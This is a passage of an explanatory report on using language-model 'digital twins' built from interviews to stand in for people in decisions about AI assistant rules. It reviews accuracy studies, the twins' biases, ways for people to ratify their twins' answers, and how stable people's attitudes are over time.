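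A ratio of 100% would not mean the twin is perfect either, because the test-retest figure is not a ceiling on its accuracy. Suppose a man supports a policy but, given two options, picks the wrong one by mistake one time in ten. Two of his answers will agree 82% of the time, while a twin that always answers "support" will match his answer 90% of the time, for a ratio of about 110%. A better twin may therefore be able to remove some of the remaining error.

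### Distortions that remain with long interviews

A company that adds up twins' answers also needs to know the direction of their errors. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier research had found in simulated respondents. Twins with both interviews and survey answers closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between label-based twins and the real participants. Twins with interviews alone closed 42%, the more relevant figure for a developer that has only interviews. The table gives four of the eight distortions.

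| Measure | Label-based twins | Twins with interviews and survey answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The twins' answers varied less than people's answers, and their opinions fit together more predictably. For example, a conservative's twin is more likely than she is to hold the standard set of conservative views. The last row comes from five experiments in which different participants read different versions of a text. The twins reacted to the differences almost five times as strongly as people did. If they are equally sensitive to the wording of the three draft rules, a small edit to one draft could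 change the company's tally much more than it would change a vote by the people themselves.

Interviews did not measurably improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants could earn real money by deciding how much to share, trust or contribute. On a scale from 0 to 1, interview-built twins missed by 0.28, the same as guessing the average choice for everyone, and twins with both kinds of data missed by 0.29. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21. The twins tended to choose what would earn them the most, a distortion the researchers call hyper-rationality. They suggest that an interview records how people see themselves and what they say they value, which may differ from how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The bus driver's twin might therefore predict which rule she would choose in a survey, but the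 company should not rely on it to predict whether she would stop using an assistant that could report her.

Accuracy also differed between groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 percentage points for label-based twins, 6.9 for interview-built twins, and 5.2 for twins with both kinds of data. The improvement from interviews alone was not statistically significant. With both kinds of data, the gap matched the one in people's own consistency. In 2024 the researchers reported that interviews also reduced accuracy gaps between racial groups, but in the revision the racial gap was 1.8 points wider for interview-built twins than for label-based ones. The gap by religious attendance was also wider than for label-based twins, even with both kinds of data.

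### The funhouse-mirror study and the Stanford reply

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much worse results. They built their twins from people's answers to more than 500 survey questions instead of from interviews. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. Each person's twin did the same tasks. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

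The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in step with people's, and 0 would mean no relation. Peng and colleagues compare their result to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also measured how close each twin's answer came to its source person's, with 100% meaning identical. The twins scored 74.8%, twins with only demographic data 74.6%, and the language model with no information about the person 73.4%. Random answers would have scored 62.9%.

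According to Peng and colleagues, the 2024 Stanford study calculated correlation for each person across questions, while their own study calculated it for each question across people. If almost everyone rates clean water highly and spam calls poorly, a twin that only reproduces this pattern will correlate well with its source person across the two questions, but its answers won't distinguish that person from others. A company that wants to know which interviewees object to reporting needs the correlation across people.

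The questions also differed. The General Social Survey is decades old, and language models may have learned typical answers to it from their training data. Many of the questions in the 19 studies were new, as is the developer's reporting question. The twins reproduced the known human tendency to stay with the default in a classic experiment on default options, but not in a newly designed one.

The five distortions in the study's title are:

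- Too little individuality: the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the bare model's answers than to the person's.
- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were also closer to those of twins with only demographic data than to the person's.
- Unequal accuracy: the twins did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
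- Ideological bias: the twins were more trusting of other people than their source persons were, and also more favorable to technology.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew more facts and reasoned better than the people they stood for.

Adding more twins does not remove errors they share. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer was about as close to the truth as the average answer of ten real people. If that held for the reporting question, the company would learn roughly as much about average opinion from its 1,000 twins as from interviewing ten people picked at random.

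Park and colleagues replied in their revision by repeating several of these tests on their own participants. Their label-based twins showed the same lack of individuality, agreeing with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the source person only 61%. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the source person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). They were also slightly closer to the person than to the demographic stereotype, and showed almost no overall political lean.

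The reply is good evidence that detailed data can make a twin resemble an individual on familiar survey questions. It doesn't show that the same twins would do well on new questions, where the funhouse-mirror twins did badly. The evidence also comes mainly from twins with both kinds of data, while the developer has only interviews. Improvements in language models may explain some of the difference, since the revision uses Claude Opus 5.5 and the other study mostly used GPT-4.1. But Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version had a correlation above 0.232.

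The researchers also found limits in the personal data. They trained a conventional statistical model on the same data plus some participants' answers to the question it had to predict. The model matched the twins' correlation with about 180 such answers, and its correlation was still below 0.29 with 650. Many of the answers people give in studies like these may be hard to predict from what they have said before.

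### Pew's test of twins as a substitute for polling

A developer who uses twins only for a forecast may care less about individual answers than about the overall result. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compares people's answers to three of Pew's own American surveys with the answers of their twins. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' percentages differed from the real ones by 12 points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions.

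According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), each of these twins was built from a panelist's demographic details, voting history and 71 answers to a 2025 survey about politics and society, not from an interview. GPT-5.1 added a short commentary on the person, written as if by a social scientist, and Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the survey one question at a time. The twins had more to go on than five demographic labels, but no personal stories like the one the bus driver told about her brother.

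The twins' errors were larger for some groups than others. They averaged 16.1 points for Republicans and people who lean Republican, compared with 13.6 for Democrats and people who lean Democratic, and 15.1 for Black adults, compared with 12.5 for white adults. The twins also made common views look nearly universal. They estimated that 86% of Democrats think billionaires are bad for the country, when the actual share was 45%. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes a general tendency to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

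According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47% of the questions had at least one option that no twin chose. This never happened among the real respondents. For instance, 11% of Americans said abortion should be illegal in all cases, compared with 0% of the twins. If the company relied on the twins' answers, it could wrongly conclude that a position has no supporters.

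The twins did badly on recent events, perhaps partly because language models learn from older text, but they were no more accurate on questions with a long public record of answers. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that the twins put approval of President Trump at 46% in both January and April 2026, when the real figures were 37% and 34%. On more than 120 questions that Pew had asked before, the average error was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed.

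Human respondents were about four times as likely as the twins to choose "not sure" where the surveys offered it. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them look more moderate. The danger-to-life rule is the middle of the company's three drafts, so its 610 votes could partly reflect the model's tendency to choose middle answers. The company could check this by repeating the query with another developer's model, though agreement between two models would not prove that both were right.

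### How much of this evidence concerns AI values

The General Social Survey questions, personality questions and games in the Stanford study do not cover how an AI system should behave. Pew Research Center gave each twin its panelist's opinion on whether more AI in daily life is good for society, but as background information, not as a question to answer. Pew's surveys did include questions about data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on. Based on the twins' answers, 3% of Americans had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 25% in reality.

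The funhouse-mirror studies come closer, since they included attitudes to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. Correlations were higher than average on questions about people's interactions with technology. But the twins expressed more acceptance of algorithmic hiring than their source persons did, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Twins can therefore rank people correctly from most to least worried and still understate how worried they all are.

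Peng and colleagues suggest that such biases may come from the model's training data or from later training in which developers reward answers that human raters prefer. If a developer used its own model to run twins in decisions about AI values, it would be using a system it had trained to behave in certain ways to find out how people want that system to behave. The twins might then repeat the developer's existing policy, and the tally would look like public support for it.

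The Collective Intelligence Project's evaluation framework tests how well models predict people's opinions about AI, using answers from the project's Global Dialogues. One question is how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with an AI chatbot. Besides accuracy, the evaluators test whether a model's predictions improve when it gets new information about a group, and whether it predicts equally well for different populations.

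This is the right subject, but the twins are models of groups. A model could predict the percentages perfectly without knowing which members hold which view. The Collective Intelligence Project presented the framework as a pilot and gave no scores in its announcement. It has also described a more personal standard, the "Volitional Turing Test", which would require an agent to reflect a person so well that she could not distinguish its choices from her own.

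None of these studies measures how well a twin built from an interview predicts that person's answer to a question about AI values, which is the evidence the developer most needs. The 69.4% from the Stanford study is a reasonable starting guess, but the results on new questions and the leaning towards technology are reasons to expect a lower figure.

### Judging a twin by the group's decision

All the individual tests so far measure whether a twin gives the same answer as its source person. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that the group's decision should turn out as it would have if the person had taken part.

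The definition begins with a decision mechanism, which is any procedure that turns what participants do into an outcome, such as a voting rule or a mediator who drafts a compromise. Each outcome has a value for each participant, called a payoff. Testing a set of twins means comparing the payoffs expected when the real people take part with those expected when twins replace some or all of them. The comparison covers every mechanism and every way of valuing outcomes under consideration, and the twins' score is the largest difference found. A score of zero means that using twins changes no one's expected payoff in any of these cases.

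The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, consider it both "too strong" and "too weak" a standard to require that each of the twin's answers match the person's. It is too strong because a twin can word an objection differently from the person without changing the outcome. It is also too weak, because small errors can grow over several rounds of discussion. A twin that slightly misstates an objection in the first round may change the draft that everyone responds to in the next.

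The researchers tested the idea with data from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants critiqued it, and the model revised its draft. The researchers then trained other models to write the critiques and used them in place of participants who were not in the training data. When untrained models wrote the critiques, the final statements were significantly worse for the people whom the models replaced. Trained models caused little or no loss, even when they replaced the whole group.

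This result is limited because the participants had written their own opinions, so the models replaced only one step. Another model, not the participants, estimated how much each person would agree with the final statement. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that only human endorsement can really establish how faithful a representative is. They also say they developed the models for simulation and do not advocate using them in place of human accountability.

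This definition, like a test that checks only the totals, suits forecasting a result better than speaking for a person. In a vote won by 610 to 250, the bus driver's twin could choose any of the three rules without changing the result, so by this standard it would represent her perfectly whichever it chose. The rule that always gives the most common answer would also pick the winner of every such vote while misreporting everyone who disagreed. Similarly, in the experiment, the choice of model made relatively little difference when only one participant was replaced, because the mediating model tended to disregard unusual critiques.

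The test becomes stricter if it covers more ways of making the decision. For example, the company could draw one ballot at random and adopt the rule on it. The bus driver's answer would then always have some chance of deciding the outcome, so replacing it with a wrong one would slightly change the odds for everyone. But few organizations would make decisions this way, so anyone who counts twins' answers as people's voices should also check whether each twin answers as its person would.

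### How mostly correct answers can reverse a decision

Suppose the company asks the 1,000 interviewees a simpler yes-or-no question, whether the assistant should report strong evidence of a serious crime. 520 would say yes and 480 would say no, but the twins give the wrong answer for 25% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents.

| | Twin says yes | Twin says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person would say yes | 390 | 130 | 520 |
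| Person would say no | 72 | 408 | 480 |
| Total | 462 | 538 | 1,000 |

The twins answer correctly for 390 supporters and 408 opponents, or 79.8% of the time, which is about as often as the Stanford participants agreed with themselves. Yet only 46.2% of the twins say yes, so the company concludes that a majority opposes reporting.

The decision flips because the twins misrepresent 130 supporters as opponents but only 72 opponents as supporters. If s is the share of people who support the proposal, and the twins misrepresent a fraction a of supporters and a fraction b of opponents, then the share of twins in support is s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b. The errors cancel only when sa = (1 − s)b.

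Less accurate twins can give the right result. If they answer wrongly for 30% of supporters and 30% of opponents, only 70% of their answers are correct, but 50.8% of them say yes, so the majority is still in favor. Overall accuracy therefore cannot show whether the twins will get a close decision right. The company has to know the error rates for supporters and opponents separately, and it can learn those only from people's real answers.

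Wrong answers are less likely to overturn a large lead. It would take 181 of them to overturn the danger-to-life rule's lead, but at the Stanford accuracy of 69.4%, about 306 answers would be wrong. The lead would disappear if enough of those errors went in the same direction, for example because the model favors middle options.

### A test plan for the developer

Before it relies on the tally, the company should ask a random sample of its interviewees new questions about how AI assistants should behave. Twenty might be enough, including the reporting question. The questions should not appear in the interview script or in any published survey, and the staff should not adjust the prompt after seeing people's answers. The twins answer the same questions, and so do two comparison groups: label-based twins and the model with no personal information. Asking participants again two weeks later would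 measure test-retest agreement, which may be lower than for familiar questions because many people will not have thought about these before. Some mismatches will also occur because people have changed their minds since the interviews a year ago.

For a close question, the test needs a fairly large sample. In the yes-or-no example, the twins understated support by 5.8 points. With 200 participants, the company could measure that error only to within about six points either way, so it might easily miss it. With 400, the margin would be just over four points. The company would then also have 400 people's real answers to the same question, which it should publish in any case. Combining those answers with the twins' is a separate statistical problem.

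The company should report errors by group and choose groups relevant to the question. Age, race, education and politics all matter, but so does experience of the police. If only 40 of the 400 participants have had a close relative arrested, an accuracy figure for them could be off by about 14 points. The company could invite more such people and give their answers less weight when it calculates the totals.

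The company should also publish a threshold before it sees any results, and have an outsider approve it. For a forecast, a sensible threshold depends on the lead. Each point wrongly moved from the leading option to the runner-up changes the lead by two points, so the measured error for each option, including its margin of uncertainty, should be less than half the lead. In the reporting case that would be 18 points. The company might also require that the twins do clearly better than label-based ones, and that accuracy for any large group be no more than five points below the average. These numbers are judgments, and outsiders can debate them more usefully before anyone knows who benefits.

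A proxy voice also needs a threshold for each person. The company might require a twin to match its source person on at least 16 of the 20 questions before counting its answers. Luck would still affect the result, since a twin that is right 70% of the time would pass about one time in four. More questions would make the test more reliable but take more of people's time.

Finally, the twins should be able to abstain. The Stanford interviews gave no clear basis for answering about half of the survey questions, but the twins answered those anyway. The company could have the model cite the passage that supports each answer, have a second model check it, and record no answer where the interview offers no support. Adding a "not sure" option would probably not be enough, because Pew's twins rarely chose it. It would also fail to distinguish a person who is unsure, which is a view worth recording,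 from a person whose interview doesn't reveal her view.

Abstentions change whose views are counted. The bus driver's twin would answer the reporting question because she talked about her brother's arrest, while the twin of someone who never mentioned the police might abstain. If 500 twins abstained, the other 500 would over-represent people with stories about crime or the police, and scaling their answers up to 1,000 would present those people's views as everyone's. The company should publish the number of abstentions next to the totals and ask the people whose twins abstained to answer the question themselves.

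## Having people check and ratify what was said in their name

The company can learn from an accuracy test that about one answer in five is wrong, but only the source persons can identify which ones. If the company shows the bus driver her twin's answer and she approves it, she has ratified it, as the law says of someone who accepts a contract that an agent signed without permission. Unlike a mandate, which covers answers she has not seen, ratification covers one particular answer that she has seen. Ratification depends on people looking at what their twins said, and the builders of Habermolt, the first public platform to try this, found that few of them do.

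### How Habermolt works

The builders and their supervisors describe the platform's design and early results in a May 2026 technical report, also called *Habermolt*. An agent interviews its user in a chat and writes what it learns into a memory, a free-text document that it uses in every later deliberation. The user decides how often the agent looks for new deliberations. Each time, the agent joins those for which it judges that it knows the user well enough, and uses the memory to write an opinion of two to four sentences without contacting the user. It is instructed to open with a clear claim, avoid hedging, and admit to having no clear position if the memory doesn't indicate one. If the user sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it interviews them on the topic first.

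Agents can read one another's opinions and propose statements that the whole group might accept. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and the platform picks the winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares proposals in pairs. A proposal wins if it beats each of the others by a majority. Sometimes none does, because most agents prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The winner then depends on chains of these pairwise victories, where each chain is only as strong as its weakest victory. A finishes ahead of B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

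A deliberation has no fixed end. When an agent adds a proposal, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposals at any time, and the result updates immediately. Once a week, each user gets an email highlighting the recent action by their agent that is most likely to misrepresent them. A language model picks this action by comparing the agent's recent actions with its memory.

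### How often users corrected their agents

By the time of the report, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had revised one.

This would matter less if the agents had represented their users well, but many of their opinions sounded alike. The researchers scored how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, with 1 meaning that two texts are practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote without their users averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents that people ran on their own software averaged 0.747, so the similarity is probably not specific to one model. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

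The researchers caution that diversity is an imperfect sign of faithful representation, since people may simply agree. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview. The comparison can't show which step causes the sameness: the interview, the memory, the writing of the opinion, or the agent's choice of deliberations. Users with long memories may be a narrower group than the rest. The researchers counted a memory as substantial if it had at least 200 characters, or about two sentences. The Stanford participants spoke thousands of words each, so their twins have much more material to draw on.

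Users made few corrections. In 12 exchanges, they told their agents how they had been misrepresented, and 9 of these ended with a saved revision. About half of the complaints followed a one-off email that pointed users to risky items, so the researchers do not treat them as typical behavior. Some users toned down a claim, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure in a description of AI. The instruction to avoid hedging may have caused some of these overstatements. Others added a position that the agent had left out or asked for simpler language. One user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favor of a world government, and the user gave up.

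People may have had little reason to check their agents. *Habermolt*'s builders describe it as a public research experiment, and Low and Duys write that nobody bothers to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything. More people might check an answer about when an assistant may call the police. Low and Duys still think getting people to return is at least as hard as representing them faithfully or combining their views.

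### Wrong answers and changed minds

The researchers identify two defects in how Habermolt handles corrections. First, the platform cannot distinguish "my agent was wrong" from "I changed my mind". Suppose the bus driver replaces her twin's choice of the strict rule with the danger-to-life rule. She may always have thought that the police should come when someone is dying. In that case the twin misrepresented her, which should count against its accuracy, and the company should correct its record of the earlier answer. Or she may have changed her mind when she read about the care home, in which case the earlier answer may have been right when the twin gave it.

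People can change their minds during the process. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans divided budgets among AI safety priorities. In one version, an agent briefly interviewed each participant and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. Participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points from start to end. When they took part in the discussion themselves, the change was 15.4 points. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since no comparison group simply answered twice. But a person who corrects her agent after reading such a discussion may well be reporting a new view.

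The Habermolt researchers suggest asking users which kind of correction they are making. This takes little effort and is worth doing, though people may misremember what they used to think. The company could also let them answer "both" or "not sure".

The second defect is that revising an opinion does not correct older opinions with the same mistake. The revision usually updates the agent's memory, so future opinions reflect the change, but the user has to find and fix each older one, and a more active agent leaves more of them. The researchers want to divide the memory into separate entries and record which contributions each entry influenced.

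Twins built from interviews make this easier. If the bus driver corrects a passage in her transcript, the company can ask her twin all its earlier questions again and show her only the answers that change. It should ask each question several times with both the old and new transcripts to rule out chance differences. She can then approve the changes in one sitting.

### Whether silence can count as approval

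Suppose the company emails all 1,000 interviewees their twins' answers and gives them a week to object. If 910 do nothing, their silence alone doesn't show that they approved, even if it would be convenient for the company to count it as approval.

English judges rejected a similar shortcut in *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). A man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that if he heard no more about it, he would consider the horse his. The nephew wanted to sell and told an auctioneer to keep the horse out of a sale, but he didn't reply to his uncle. The court held that there was no contract because the uncle could not treat silence as acceptance, even though he had judged his nephew's wishes correctly.

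Silence can express agreement in other settings. If the chair of a committee proposes moving the next meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections, and hears none, the committee has agreed. In 1979 the philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions for this kind of consent. People must know that the situation calls for them to agree or object, they must have a reasonable and clearly limited time to do so, and objecting must be fairly easy and not have very bad consequences for them. An interviewee who never opened the email does not meet the first condition. She may meet them all if she opened it, understood that the answer would count unless she objected, and could object with one click, but the company usually cannot tell whether she read it properly.

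Suppose a person has signed a mandate under which her digital twin's answers count unless she objects. If she stays silent, an answer counts because she signed the mandate, and her silence gives it no further legitimacy.

Silence is also poor evidence that an answer is accurate. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues ran a mock election with 241 people in two Michigan libraries, using machines that print a paper ballot for the voter to check. They altered one race on every printed ballot. Without prompting, 40% of participants looked at their printouts and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. An official who treated silence as approval would have accepted more than 93% of the altered ballots.

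People may take more care in a real election, but probably not much more. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study in a real polling place where the ballot had 18 contests. Half the voters did not inspect their ballots, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds. Voters seem to lack the habit of checking more than the ability. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required people to examine altered ballots and concluded that voters can find the errors.

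### How many errors voluntary checking finds

Suppose twins answer for 1,000 interviewees, one answer each, and 200 of the answers are wrong. About 9% of Habermolt's users ever revised an opinion. If 9% of the interviewees check their twins' answers, and those answers are no more likely than the rest to be wrong, 90 people will find and correct about 18 errors. The other 182 errors stay in the tally, so accuracy rises only from 80% to 81.8%. More than 9% might check, since some Habermolt users may have checked and found nothing to change. But some people who check will miss an error.

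The company might then announce that only 18 of 1,000 people, or 1.8%, had corrected their twins. That would be true but misleading, because 18 of the 90 people who looked, or 20%, found an error. The company can calculate the 20% figure only if it records who viewed their answers. Even then, the people who choose to look may not be typical.

### Why approval can be too easy

People may also approve a digital twin that answers new questions differently from them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in Britain build agents to represent them on questions about home energy. In interviews scheduled for an hour, participants corrected a written description of themselves, tested the agent on three scenarios and refined it where its answers differed from theirs. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But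 when participants and their agents responded to new scenarios separately, agreement ranged from nearly complete to almost none. The agents expressed stronger opinions than the participants and never chose "neither", though some participants did. With only 12 participants, the study can't show how common such differences are.

Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own. One wanted poor households to get cheaper energy only if they used it at certain times, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would find it hard to change their routines. The participant then said the agent had captured everything they would want. Fell thinks taking part in building an agent can make people trust it too much. They see it succeed after several corrections, they may take general statements to be specifically about them, and they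 like answers that make them look considerate.

If the bus driver reads her twin's answer, understands it and decides that it is better than her own, she can adopt it as hers, as people do when they sign a letter someone else drafted. But her approval doesn't show that the twin predicted her view. If the model leans towards moderate rules and most of 1,000 people accept whatever it suggests, the tally will also lean that way, possibly by a lot, even though a real person approved every answer. No interviewee would notice, because each sees only her own twin.

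People approve requests less carefully when they get them often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high rate is partly justified. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An interviewee who is asked to approve a new answer every week may start approving them without close attention too.

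Vague wording makes approval even easier. Anthis and colleagues first had agents draft written policies for simulated people. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended as early as possible. The researchers then switched to dividing a fixed budget, where giving more to one priority means giving less to another. The company should likewise ask people to approve a choice among its three rules, rather than a statement such as "the assistant should report crimes responsibly", which supporters of all three could accept.

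### Four ways to get more answers checked

The table compares voluntary checking with four remedies, again supposing that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. It assumes that checking an answer takes five minutes, including reading about the care home, and that a topic interview takes ten. Every row except the first also assumes that everyone the company contacts responds and notices every error.

| Method | People's time | Errors corrected | What the company may claim |
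|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary checking by 9% | 7.5 hours | 18 | "Everyone had the chance to object, and 90 people looked." |
| Approval before an answer counts | 83 hours | 200 | "Each person approved the answer we counted for them." |
| Approval of a random sample of 200 | 17 hours | About 40 | "We estimate that 20% of the answers are wrong, give or take five points." |
| Alerts for 100 high-stakes answers | 8 hours | About 20, or more if the alerts also target likely errors | "People checked the answers where a mistake would matter most." |
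| Topic interview before the twin answers | 167 hours | Unknown | "These people told us their views on this subject before their twins answered." |

**Approval before an answer counts** is the only method in which people ratify every answer in the tally. Anyone who doesn't respond drops out, so if 300 people approve their answers, the company's tally is 300. Approving a choice among three rules also takes people almost as long as choosing for themselves. Approval makes more sense when the twin has done something laborious, such as ranking 15 proposals or writing a detailed argument.

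**A random sample** costs less and shows how reliable the other answers are, but it does not ratify them. With a sample of 200, the company can afford to telephone people who ignore its emails. If only enthusiasts answer, the sample is no longer random. Half of the people could choose a rule before seeing their twin's answer, and the other half could see the answer first and then say whether they approve. If 80% of the first group match their twins and 90% of the second group approve, the ten-point gap suggests that seeing the answer influenced people. With 100 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap almost that large, so the company would need a larger sample to be sure.

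**Alerts** use people's time where an error would do the most harm. The company could contact people when the result is close, or when a question concerns something they care deeply about, as the police do for the bus driver. A language model could also pick out likely errors, as in Habermolt's weekly email. But the model compares the answer with what the person said earlier, so it can't detect that the interview was misleading or out of date.

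The content of an alert matters too. In Bernhard and colleagues' mock election, spoken reminders to check the printout raised the share of people who reported the error to an average of 14%. When participants also had a written list of candidates to vote for, 73% of those who kept to the list reported the error. They could compare the printout with the list instead of relying on memory. The company could similarly show the bus driver her own words about her brother next to the twin's answer, or tell her that nothing in her interview supports that answer.

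People may also catch more errors if they are asked to check at the right time. In the Center for Civic Design's small study *How voters review and verify ballots*, 11 of the 16 voters who made a mistake on the machine fixed it, but voters were not much in the habit of checking the final printout. The Habermolt researchers suggest asking users to review answers when they are already on the platform.

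The company could abuse alerts by choosing who receives them. If it wanted fewer votes for the strict rule, it could alert only the 250 people whose twins chose it. If a fifth of those answers were wrong, 50 people would switch to other rules, but nobody would correct the twins that had wrongly chosen another rule over the strict one. The total would be biased even though every correction was genuine. An outsider should therefore approve the criteria for sending alerts before anyone sees the answers.

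**A topic interview** is meant to prevent errors rather than correct them. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, the agent explained the subject, asked for the participant's view and then asked two follow-up questions. Participants generally agreed that their agents represented them accurately and said nothing they wouldn't have said themselves. These are the participants' own judgments, so the overtrust that Fell describes may have made them more favorable.

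The interview has to cover the question the twin will answer. In Fell's study, agents did worst on slowing down electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, which the interviews had not explicitly covered. The wording of the question also matters. Low and Duys give the example of a parent who leans towards banning social media for under-15s when asked about children's mental health, but against a ban when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The company should therefore have an outsider write the questions. Once the bus driver has explained which rule she prefers and why, her twin is no longer needed for that choice. It could still help if the staff rewrite the rules the following week and want to know how she might react.

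### Reporting checked and unchecked answers

Suppose 400 interviewees sign mandates and the company sends each person their twin's answer. Within the deadline, 150 approve the answer, 30 correct it, 40 open the message but do nothing, and 180 never open it. The company should publish these four numbers along with the totals for each group, so that nobody mistakes 400 counted answers for 400 approved ones.

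The mandate should let each person decide in advance whether her twin's answer counts unless she objects or only if she approves it. Most of Fell's participants preferred to give general consent and then hear about specific uses, with the option to refuse. They were considering uses of their agents, not single answers in a vote, but some interviewees would probably choose to let answers count unless they object, for the same reason.

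The company should then check whether the unchecked answers affect the result. If the danger-to-life rule leads among the 180 people who responded as well as among all 400, the company can say so. If the rule leads only because of the 220 who didn't respond, the company should say that the result depends on answers nobody has ratified, and use the rest of the three weeks to call those people.

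## Keeping the twin current as the person's values change

The bus driver may approve an answer today but give a different one next spring. Her transcript is already a year old, and unless someone updates it, her twin will keep basing its answers on the life she described then.

### Changes in the person, the facts and the model

Value drift is a change in the source person's values or views after the interview. Suppose the bus driver's daughter joins the police and tells her mother about a tip that saved a child. The bus driver may come to favor the danger-to-life rule while her twin keeps choosing the strict one.

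The facts behind a question can also change while her values stay the same. A year ago the assistant knew only what users typed into it, and now it can read their email and files. Because she doesn't want the police arresting people on thin evidence, she might object now to a reporting rule she wouldn't have minded then. Her transcript may still be a good guide to her views, provided the prompt describes what the assistant can now do.

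A new version of the language model can change the twin's answer even if the bus driver's views and the facts stay the same, because the new version may give more or less weight to the passage about her brother. The company needs to know which of the three has changed so that it can respond correctly. It should ask her again if her views have changed, rewrite the question if the facts have, and test the twin again if the model has. These changes can overlap, since someone who learns how much the assistant can read may rethink her views on privacy in general.

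### How stable people's attitudes are

The best evidence on stability comes from the General Social Survey, which questioned three groups of Americans three times each, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Hout and Hastings, 2016) uses these panels to estimate how much of the variation in answers reflects lasting differences between people rather than noise. On a scale where 1 means no noise, 133 of 293 items scored 0.70 or higher. Fifteen scored below 0.40, most of them about discrimination and racial stereotypes. Some of the apparent noise was probably real change, because a recession and the election of Barack Obama altered the circumstances the questions were about.

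Someone who gives different answers two years apart may have changed her mind, been in a different mood, or misread the question. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) separated lasting change from these other causes by comparing two accounts of how people answer. Under "active updating", an experience changes a person's view, and the new view becomes her starting point. Under "settled dispositions", she has a baseline acquired early in life and returns to it after any temporary change.

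The accounts make different predictions about her third answer. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If they have settled dispositions, both earlier answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated this equation for 183 survey items:

expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the more recent answer's share of that prediction. A φ of 0.5 is consistent with people having settled dispositions, and a φ near 1 with people actively updating their views. There was no evidence of updating for 75 of the items, and φ was only slightly above 0.5 for most of the others.

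One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all the changes had been noise, about half of those people, or 129, would have kept the new answer in the third round. Since 147 did, Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. That estimate may be a little low. If people who really changed always kept the new answer and the rest kept it half the time, the number would be about 37, still under 2%. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change over two years below 1% of the sample on most items, and it did not exceed 5% on any item.

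*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) analyzed the same items with a different statistical method, taking each panel separately. A model of settled dispositions fit better in 71% of 536 tests, a model of active updating fit better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The only three items that favored updating in every panel were reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

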